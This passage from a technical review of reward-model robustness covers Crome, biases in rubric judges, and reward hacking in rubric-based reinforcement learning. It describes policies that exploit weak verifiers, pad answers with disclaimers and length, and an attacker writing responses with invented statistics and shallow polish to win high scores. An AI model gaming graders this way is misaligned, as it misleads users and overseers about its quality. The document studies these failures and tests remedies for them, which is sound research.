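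The weakness on precise instructions may come from the oracle's criteria. In the global-warming example, these criteria are broad qualities such as clarity and completeness, and a response can have both while breaking an instruction about its exact length or wording. Changing the oracle prompt to reserve one of the five attributes for explicit constraints would test this explanation.

Crome's advantage also shrank when Srivastava and colleagues repeated the comparison after training all the models on 20,000 prompts from Skywork, a preference data set that produces stronger reward models than UltraFeedback does.

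| Model trained on the Skywork sample | RewardBench, average of four categories | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.4% | 76.36% |
| RRM | 88.6% | 79.70% |
| Crome | 90.4% | 81.59% |

When trained on a sample of Skywork's preference pairs, Crome led RRM by 1.8 points on RewardBench, 1.9 on reWordBench and only 1.2 on safety. The leads were probably small because a reward model can already learn from Skywork's pairs much of what Crome's rewrites add to UltraFeedback, particularly about when to refuse. The ordinary model trained on this sample, without an oracle, criteria or rewrites, also scored higher on reWordBench than Crome did after training on all of UltraFeedback (76.4% against 72.7%). It therefore makes sense for a developer with a limited budget to try better preference data first.

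Even when RRM was given 50% more data of the same kind (from UltraFeedback) to match the amount Crome used, it did worse than Crome on 21 of the 23 edits.

### How much comes from the oracle

Crome's reward model scored about 3 points higher on RewardBench than its oracle, Gemini 2.0 Flash, but the oracle judged the pairs without a rubric. CARMO's results suggest that a rubric could have closed the gap.

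The results by category suggest that some of Crome's gain comes from the oracle's knowledge. Crome improved most over other reward models on safety, but there it beat Gemini, the oracle that wrote its training pairs, by only 0.7 points, compared with 3.6 to 3.9 points on both kinds of chat and on reasoning. With Gemma-3-27B-IT as the oracle, the reward model was 2.6 points worse than its oracle on safety. A fair test of the causal method would let the same oracle write its criteria, apply them to RewardBench and reWordBench, and compare the results with Crome's.

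### Whether a judge follows its rubric

Crome doesn't use a rubric when scoring, but for models that do, changing the rubric is the most direct test of whether they judge by its criteria at all. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way, a small general-purpose model not specially trained to use rubrics. They used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians.

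The first test kept the criterion fixed and changed the response. Another language model, Mistral-7B, wrote one response to satisfy the criterion and one to violate it. The judge passed the first and failed the second in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. Deciding each verdict by coin toss would give 25%.

They then kept the response and had Mistral-7B reverse the criterion. The judge changed its verdict in 16.8% of cases for responses written by Gemma and 32.2% for responses written by Llama. A judge that ignored the criterion would never change its verdict, so on Gemma's responses the judge came closer to ignoring the criterion than to following it.

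The second experiment probably overstates the fault. Suppose a criterion requires the response to recommend a certain drug, and the reversed version requires it to advise against that drug. A response that doesn't mention the drug fails both versions, so a correct judge would give the same verdict each time. Bagaria and colleagues checked samples by hand and acknowledge that errors in constructing the responses may have contributed to the first experiment's result. Even so, a judge this unresponsive should not supply rewards, and the same test is easy to run on a stronger judge.

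Bagaria and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of the criterion, without the response, and it did better than chance. This is weaker evidence of a fault, because some criteria are harder to meet than others. A response is more likely to be polite than to name the right initial dose of a drug, and a classifier can learn that difference from the wording of the criteria.

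### The order of the options and criteria

Another kind of test changes the rubric's layout but not its meaning. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. They presented the descriptions in ten orders, with every score appearing twice in each position. A model that would give a story a 4 should choose the description of 4 wherever it appears, so over the ten orders it would choose each position 20% of the time.

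Most judges favored some positions over others. On a set of news summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first option 27.8% of the time, while the larger GPT-OSS-120B chose each position close to 20% of the time. Because the direction of the bias differs between models, no single layout avoids it for all of them.

When a judge scored several criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria also affected the scores. This is relevant to systems such as Rubric-ARROW, which produce all their verdicts in a single pass.

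Xu and colleagues ranked four responses to each prompt and found that changing only the order of the score options changed which one ranked first for 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these changes must involve responses of nearly equal quality, where the choice matters little. Averaging over random orders reduces the problem. For the judges that benefited, using three orders improved agreement with human ratings about two-thirds as much as using ten. The extra runs helped less for judges that had little bias to begin with.

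The order of two responses can also affect a judge that compares them. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which introduces Rubric-ARM, reports that reversing the order changed the accuracy of a competing judge, RM-R1-7B, from 81.8% to 69.9% on InfoBench, while Rubric-ARM's accuracy was stable. Rubric-ARM's developers ran this test themselves. They randomise the order during training, which is an easy precaution for any pairwise judge. Reward models without rubrics also have position biases. Fein and colleagues found one in every model they tested, with preferences that varied by 2% to 28% across the positions of multiple-choice answers.

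### Rewording the rubric

*PReMISE* (2026) tests sensitivity to wording by having a language model rewrite each rubric definition, told not to add or remove any requirement, and then scoring the same responses with the new text. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) scores one answer with five similar rubrics and checks whether a given rubric's score agrees with most of the others.

A judge may also give different verdicts on the identical prompt, so a tester has to subtract that variation when measuring the effect of rewording. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for 25 judges from six providers. If a judge repeats its verdict 95% of the time with the same prompt and 90% of the time with a reworded one, rewording has lowered agreement by 5 points. *JudgeSense* found that rewording lowered agreement for almost every judge and task, and for nearly every judge the largest drop was in rating coherence.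 Coherence is a broad quality, so rewording can change how a judge interprets it more than it can change how a judge interprets a specific check, such as whether an answer names a virus.

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini a rubric in its original form, with the criteria in reverse order, and in different words. Results tended to shift more for methods that put the raw rubric into the prompt than for the paper's own method, which first converts the rubric into a fixed specification and adjusts the distribution of scores afterwards. A fixed specification makes scores more repeatable, but if it contains a misreading of the rubric, that error will be repeated too.

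### Length and style with a rubric in the prompt

Tests of length bias in rubric-based scoring have given milder results, but most of them measure correlations rather than editing the responses. *PerceptionRubrics* (2026) scored image captions against rubrics and measured the correlation between score and caption length. It was −0.08 for captions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is not statistically significant, and 0.17 for captions by Kimi K2.6, where length would account for about 3% of the variation in scores. The paper concludes that its rubrics separate verbosity from quality. The low correlations fit that conclusion, but they were calculated across captions of different images. As with ODIN's quality score, a judge could favour the longer of two captions for the same image without producing a high correlation overall.

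Human preferences provide a useful baseline, because people favour longer responses too. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which evaluates spoken dialogue systems, measured a length bias of 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people, about three-quarters as much. Some of the human preference for length may be legitimate. These figures do not isolate the effect of a rubric.

RM-Bench comes closer to a controlled test. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), it gives each correct and incorrect answer in three styles and combines them into nine pairs. *CDRRM* compares published results on the hard setting, where the incorrect answer has the more elaborate style. The best reward model that outputs only a score reached 54.3%, barely better than guessing. R3, which reads a rubric, reached 71.9%. BR-RM-Qwen-8B, a judge that writes out its reasoning but that *CDRRM* does not class as rubric-based,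 reached 76.1%. Some of the resistance to style that developers credit to rubrics may therefore come from reasoning before the verdict.

*PReMISE* adds a harder test, in which a language model attacks the rubric. For each prompt, the attacker writes a response meant to score at least 7 out of 10 without deserving it, using a named strategy such as polished formatting over shallow content, irrelevant detail, invented statistics, or correct statements mixed with subtle errors. Such a response can meet the wording of a criterion while defeating its purpose. Padding and typing errors seldom do this. A developer can run the same attack on a rubric-trained model like Crome by giving the attacker the oracle's criteria, even though the reward model is never given them.

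## What happens when a policy is optimised against the reward model

The tests described so far use preselected responses. Training pushes a policy towards any response that scores well, even by mistake, so it can expose faults that no tester thought to look for. Crome was more robust than RRM and an ordinary reward model in best-of-N sampling and DPO, although compliance with harmful requests still increased with N. Studies of reinforcement learning on rubric scores report a clearer failure, in which the rubric score rises while the responses get worse by other measures.

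### How selection finds mistakes

Suppose 1 response in 100 contains something that makes a reward model score it far too high. On a benchmark of 1,000 pairs, such a response would be the worse of the two in about 10 pairs, so the fault would lower accuracy by about one percentage point. Best-of-N sampling, however, selects an overrated response whenever one appears. The chance of at least one appearing is $1 - 0.99^4$, or 4%, among four responses, and $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or 28%, among 32.

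Small, common errors matter too. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent error, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-scoring of 32 responses is on average 1.46 points better than a typical response, and the reward model overrates it by another 1.46 points. In this case, sampling more responses still improves quality, but only half as much as the score rises. Quality falls with more sampling when the highest scores come mainly from errors on poor responses.

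Best-of-N can select only from what the policy already writes, whereas reinforcement learning changes how often each kind of response occurs. If a kind of response that appears once in 100 samples gets a high score, training makes it more common, and it may eventually become the norm. This causes a distribution shift, so the reward model has to score responses unlike those it was trained on. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model slows this shift but applies equally to good and bad changes.

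### Best-of-N sampling with Crome

Srivastava and colleagues had Crome and RRM each pick a response to prompts from RewardBench, then asked GPT-4 which pick was better. The last column below excludes ties.

| N | Crome's pick better | RRM's pick better | Tie | Crome's share of decided cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 28.0% | 14.1% | 57.8% | 66.5% |
| 8 | 34.4% | 17.2% | 48.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 41.1% | 20.4% | 38.5% | 66.9% |
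| 32 | 45.5% | 22.0% | 32.5% | 67.4% |

Crome won about two-thirds of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, and the results against the ordinary reward model were almost identical. This share barely changed with N, the number of responses to choose from. Crome's wins increased with N because there were fewer ties, as one would expect if many ties occur because both models picked the same response. Two models choosing at random would pick the same response a quarter of the time when there are four, but only 3% of the time when there are 32.

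Srivastava and colleagues argue that Crome is also robust to rare spurious cues, which tend to appear at large N. If this robustness were a major part of its advantage, its share of decided cases should have grown more as N increased. The comparison is also relative, so it cannot show whether either model's picks were better at N = 32 than at N = 4.

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, so responses can be scored without a judge. Srivastava and colleagues report that the answers Crome picked were correct more often than those picked by the other two models at every N they compared, up to 16. All the accuracies fall between about 85% and 89%, so Crome's lead is at most a few points.

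### Harmful requests

The results on WildGuardTest, which contains both harmful and harmless requests, are less encouraging. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the selected response complied with.

| N | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 4 | 36.1% | 35.9% | 34.6% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 16 | 39.3% | 39.3% | 36.7% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

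The rise in the rate with N means that all three reward models, including Crome, tended to prefer a harmful answer to a refusal when the sample contained both. Picking at random would have kept the rate the same at every N, and reliably preferring refusals would have lowered it, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a refusal. Crome preferred the harmful answer less often than the other two. Its rate rose by 7.2 points between N = 2 and N = 32, compared with 9.4 for the ordinary model, and at N = 32 it reached the level the other two had reached at N = 16.

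Crome's 87% accuracy on RewardBench's safety pairs would not have predicted this, because those pairs cover a fixed set of responses. Here the policy generated up to 32 candidates per request, and one overrated candidate was enough.

Refusals of harmless requests fell as N grew, from 7.6% to 6.0% with Crome and from 7.4% to 5.8% with the ordinary model. Selection thus favoured compliance in general, whether or not the request was harmful. At most values of N, the responses Crome picked for harmless requests were refusals slightly more often than those the other models picked. The difference never exceeded 0.9 percentage points, so Crome's lower rate of compliance with harmful requests did not come from refusing everything.

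### Training a policy on Crome's preferences

For DPO, Srivastava and colleagues generated responses with the policy, Gemma-2-9B-IT, and used each reward model to label which were better. They tested the trained policies on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model. That judge tends to favour long answers, so the benchmark also gives a length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result if both answers had been equally long.

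| Reward model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 52.4% | 77.7% | 3,572 |
| ODIN | 41.5% | 38.5% | 1,866 |
| RRM | 56.2% | 79.6% | 3,774 |
| Crome | 59.9% | 78.5% | 3,445 |

The lengths have no unit in the table. They are probably in characters, since 3,445 tokens would be roughly 2,500 words per answer.

Crome's policy won slightly less often than RRM's before the correction for length and 3.7 points more often after it. Its answers were 9% shorter than RRM's, but only 4% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model. The correction still lowered its win rate by 18.6 points, so a large part of its raw win rate depended on length.

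The policy trained against ODIN, which separates length but no other cue from quality, wrote answers about half as long and had the lowest win rate on both measures, so short answers alone are not evidence of a good reward model.

Crome's training pairs may partly explain why the answers are long, since the better response in the global-warming example was usually the longer one. But the comparison leaves out the policy before DPO, so it does not show whether training with Crome lengthened the answers or they were already long.

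### Reinforcement learning on rubric scores

Srivastava and colleagues used only best-of-N and DPO to test Crome's effect on a policy. The evidence on reinforcement learning comes from a different kind of reward, in which a general language model reads the rubric and grades each response. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* calls this model the verifier and examines two ways the reward can go wrong. The verifier may pass a response that does not meet a criterion, or the rubric may omit something important, which makes the reward unreliable even when the verifier applies the rubric correctly.

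The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. In each field, they trained it once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, whose grades were not used in training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics, so any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's must come from the grading.

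### When the verifier makes mistakes

With the weak verifier, the training score climbed steeply while the panel's score rose much less and levelled off. To measure how much of the policy's progress was false, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier newly passed since the previous checkpoint, 25 training steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly passed criteria are worth 100 points and all three members reject criteria worth 39 points, the rate is 39%.

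| Verifier | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

These rates show how strongly optimisation concentrates a grader's errors. On responses from the untrained policy, only 10.3% of GPT-4o-mini's medical verdicts were passes that a majority of the panel rejected. That figure covers all verdicts, whereas the earlier rates cover only new passes, but the contrast is still large. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical verdicts, only nine percentage points less than GPT-OSS-120B. Training against GPT-4o-mini nevertheless produced about seven times as many false passes across both fields.

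The false passes fell into three groups of similar size. In 36% of cases the response met only part of a criterion. Under the earlier rubric for the question about colds, for example, an answer might say that antibiotics act on bacteria but omit that they do not act on viruses. In 35% the verifier accepted something that the response only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related statement in place of the required one. The stronger verifier made fewer of these mistakes than the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in exploitation under the weak verifier.

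The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of verdicts by medical and science experts, its members agreed with the experts about as well as GPT-OSS-120B did (79 to 81 versus 80, where 100 is perfect agreement). Some of the strong verifier's "false" passes may therefore be errors by the panel, although requiring all three members to reject a criterion makes that less likely.

HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by clinicians, provides an outside check on the medical runs. The policy trained with the weak verifier improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. By the printed scores, it lost about a fifth of its gain, though the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still at 0.316 at step 450.

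### When the rubric leaves things out

Better grading did not solve the second problem. After the medical run with the strong verifier, the researchers asked the panel's three models to compare the trained policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The counts in the paper's appendix, which exclude ties and cover 432 prompts, give 86.3% and 82.2%. On 304 of those 432 prompts, the judges favoured the trained policy when using the rubric and the starting model when not using it.

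The judges also rated each response without the rubric, scoring five aspects and overall quality from 1 to 7. Completeness rose from 4.56 to 5.63 and safety hardly changed, but conciseness fell from 5.71 to 2.80, relevance from 5.91 to 4.82, factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and overall quality from 4.91 to 3.89.

This pattern may arise because criteria about what to include carry 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. It is much easier to list facts an answer should contain than to foresee every way it might mislead or wander off the point. The breakdown below shows how often the policy met each type of criterion before and after training.

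| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| A style, such as plain language | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Absence of something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Absence of errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |

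Overall, satisfaction of the "contains" criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the "leaves out" criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in disclaimers, which a policy can add to almost any medical answer without any gain in medical knowledge. The improvement was far smaller for specific statements, which carry half the weight.

Changing the weights after training would not have exposed the problem. Even with both groups weighted equally, the policy's rubric score would have risen by about 6.5 points, because scores in one group rose much more than they fell in the other. Training with different weights might have produced a different policy, but the researchers leave that experiment for later work.

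Average response length grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. For a given prompt, responses that met more of the "contains" criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while the "leaves out" criteria showed no such relationship. These are correlations, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the rubrics caused the decline.

The factual correctness score could have fallen even if the policy's knowledge had not changed, because the judges' scale depends on the number of incorrect claims, not their proportion. Longer responses contained more claims and more incorrect ones, but the proportion that were wrong barely changed with rubric satisfaction. The scale gives 5 points for one or two incorrect claims and 3 points for three or four. If 10% of claims are wrong, a response with 10 claims has one error and scores 5, while a response with 28 has about three and scores 3. A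 patient reading the longer response would still see more false statements.

The judges without a rubric also had instructions that favoured certain qualities. They had to pay special attention to factual correctness, mark down a response that "lists many items but gets several wrong", and rate conciseness before giving an overall score. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but part of the split reflects a choice about what to value, and looser instructions might have narrowed it.

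The conflict was milder on HealthBench questions, where the rubric judges preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts and the rubric-free judges preferred the starting model on 57%. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to criteria about leaving things out, and the paper treats the smaller effect as consistent with that better balance. However, the same policy was used, and it had been trained on the unbalanced rubrics. The result therefore shows that a balanced rubric gives a more accurate evaluation, but not that training on one would prevent the damage.

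### Dropping criteria at random

Shan and Shao describe the exploitation of a rubric as overfitting to a single estimate of what counts as good. *Rubric Dropout* tests a remedy based on a similar idea. At each training step it removes a random fraction $f$ of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and scores the response on the rest:

$$r_S(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{k \in S} w_k \, s(c_k,x,y)}{\sum_{k \in S} w_k}$$

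Here $S$ is the set of criteria kept for this step, $w_k$ is again the weight of criterion $c_k$, and the grade $s$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric, because GRPO compares them with one another. The judge still grades every criterion in one call, so the method needs no extra judge calls.

The effect is easiest to see with two responses that both lead their group by 10 points. One gets its lead from a single criterion worth 10, and the other from ten criteria worth 1 each. With half the criteria dropped, both leads average 5 points. The first is either 0 or 10 at any given step, while the second usually stays between 3 and 7. In general the variance of the lead is

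$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 \delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the response's result on criterion $k$ is above or below the group's average. Training therefore gets a noisier signal about responses that depend on one criterion. The researchers offer this as motivation and not as a proven mechanism. A template that satisfies many criteria at once, such as a tidy summary with headings, would look like the second response and get a steady reward.

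They also tried to solve part of that problem with Block Dropout, which groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group together. If three criteria all require clear organisation and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, independent dropout removes all three only 12.5% of the time, while Block Dropout removes them 50% of the time.

The experiments trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded responses to new prompts from HealthBench-Hard and from ResearchQA, a set of research questions. Without dropout, the largest policy's score on medical questions from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising to 72%. The next table gives the stronger judge's average score late in training,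 over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy size | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 28.2% | 29.2% | 30.1% | 50.4% | 56.8% | 57.4% |
| 4 billion | 23.2% | 23.9% | 26.2% | 41.6% | 47.0% | 43.7% |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3% | 18.0% | 16.3% | 34.4% | 36.8% | 37.8% |

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria during training helped in 11 of the 12 comparisons and made no difference in the other. Dropping 60% was tested only on the largest medical policy, which scored 27.7%, half a point lower than without dropout.

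The gains in science are convincing for the largest model, but those in medicine are hard to distinguish from chance. Almost every figure comes from one training run, but the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy at 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2%, three points above training without dropout, and the other averaged 23.1%, slightly below it. The paper's main results use the better run, but its comparison with Block Dropout uses the worse one, which gives Block Dropout a 2.8-point lead. Averaging both runs of each method reduces that lead to about 0.9 points.

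Dropout also slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the largest policy peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell 21.5 points. With half the criteria removed, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Stopping training without dropout at its peak would have given a policy about ten points better than the late average with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is.

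Both judges in these experiments used a rubric, although the evaluation rubrics differed from the training ones. The results therefore show that dropout reduces exploitation of a weak judge, but not whether it would have prevented the loss of conciseness and relevance that judges without a rubric found in the other study.

### Warning signs during training

The training score is the least useful signal. In the experiments with dropout, the largest medical policies all averaged about 98% on their training rubrics late in the run, however much they had declined on new questions. A developer needs to grade saved responses in at least two other ways, and the combination points to the cause:

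| Training judge with rubric | Stronger judge with the same rubric | Judge without the rubric | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Levels off or falls | Falls | The policy is exploiting grading errors |
| Rises | Rises | Falls | The rubric omits something important |
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, unless the judges share a bias |

The direction of each curve matters more than the distance between the curves. A judge that is always two points too strict lowers the whole curve but cannot make it bend downwards. The curve could bend downwards if the judge's errors change as the policy's style changes, which is a reason to read some of the responses as well.

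Response length is easy to track, but an increase doesn't always mean the policy has got worse. Medical responses became 4.1 times as long with the weak verifier and 2.8 times as long with the strong one, yet the policy trained with the strong verifier held its gains on HealthBench. When responses grow longer, it is worth counting the claims in a sample and checking how many are false. Both the number and the proportion of false claims are worth recording, since a policy can keep the proportion steady and still give readers more errors.

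Late in training without dropout, responses consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response ran to the maximum length. The policy's word choices also varied less than with dropout (entropy was 0.295 against 0.347 in science).

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a check that needs no outside judge, called the self-internalization gap. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's prompt, samples ten responses, and then calculates how probable the same policy makes those responses with and without the rubric in view:

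$$\Delta = \text{average of}\left[\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\right]$$

Both terms are average log-probabilities per token, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$ with the rubric and $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$ without it. If they are −0.6 and −0.9, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would write with it. In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the score's own peak. Under the weak verifier, the gap stalled or reversed while the training score was still rising.

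This check cannot reveal a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric it was given. In the medical run with the strong verifier, the gap kept closing until the end, but judges who were not given the rubric still preferred the starting model.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The evidence best supports using a stronger verifier. This cut false passes to about a seventh and reduced the drop in overall quality, judged without a rubric, from 2.26 points to 0.95 in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. Stronger verifiers cost more to run, so developers often use weak ones. Stopping training at the right time also works if the developer has a trustworthy signal for when to stop. Across three policy sizes, stopping when the self-internalization gap peaked gave a panel score at most 0.13 percentage points below the best, compared with up to 1.81 when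 stopping at the peak training score.

Giving more weight to the criteria that best separate a policy's current responses seems to make the problem worse. *Rubric Dropout* tested a simplified version of POW3R, which weights criteria this way. The policy trained with it scored 27.0% on medical questions late in training, compared with 28.2% for ordinary training, though this was again a single run. RIFL instead adds fixed criteria that penalise known tricks, but somebody has to notice the tricks first.

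None of these experiments trains a policy by reinforcement learning against a rubric-trained reward model like Crome. Crome might avoid some of the failures described here, because it does not add up points for included items and some of its training pairs penalise padding. But it might also have the same failures, since many of its upgraded responses are longer than the originals.

Crome's existing policy results are also an uncertain guide because they all use the pairwise version, whereas GRPO and PPO normally need a score for each response. The Bradley-Terry version provides one, but its lead over RRM on RewardBench was smaller. A direct test would train the same policy against the Bradley-Terry versions of Crome, RRM and the ordinary reward model, and have judges with and without a rubric grade the responses throughout training.
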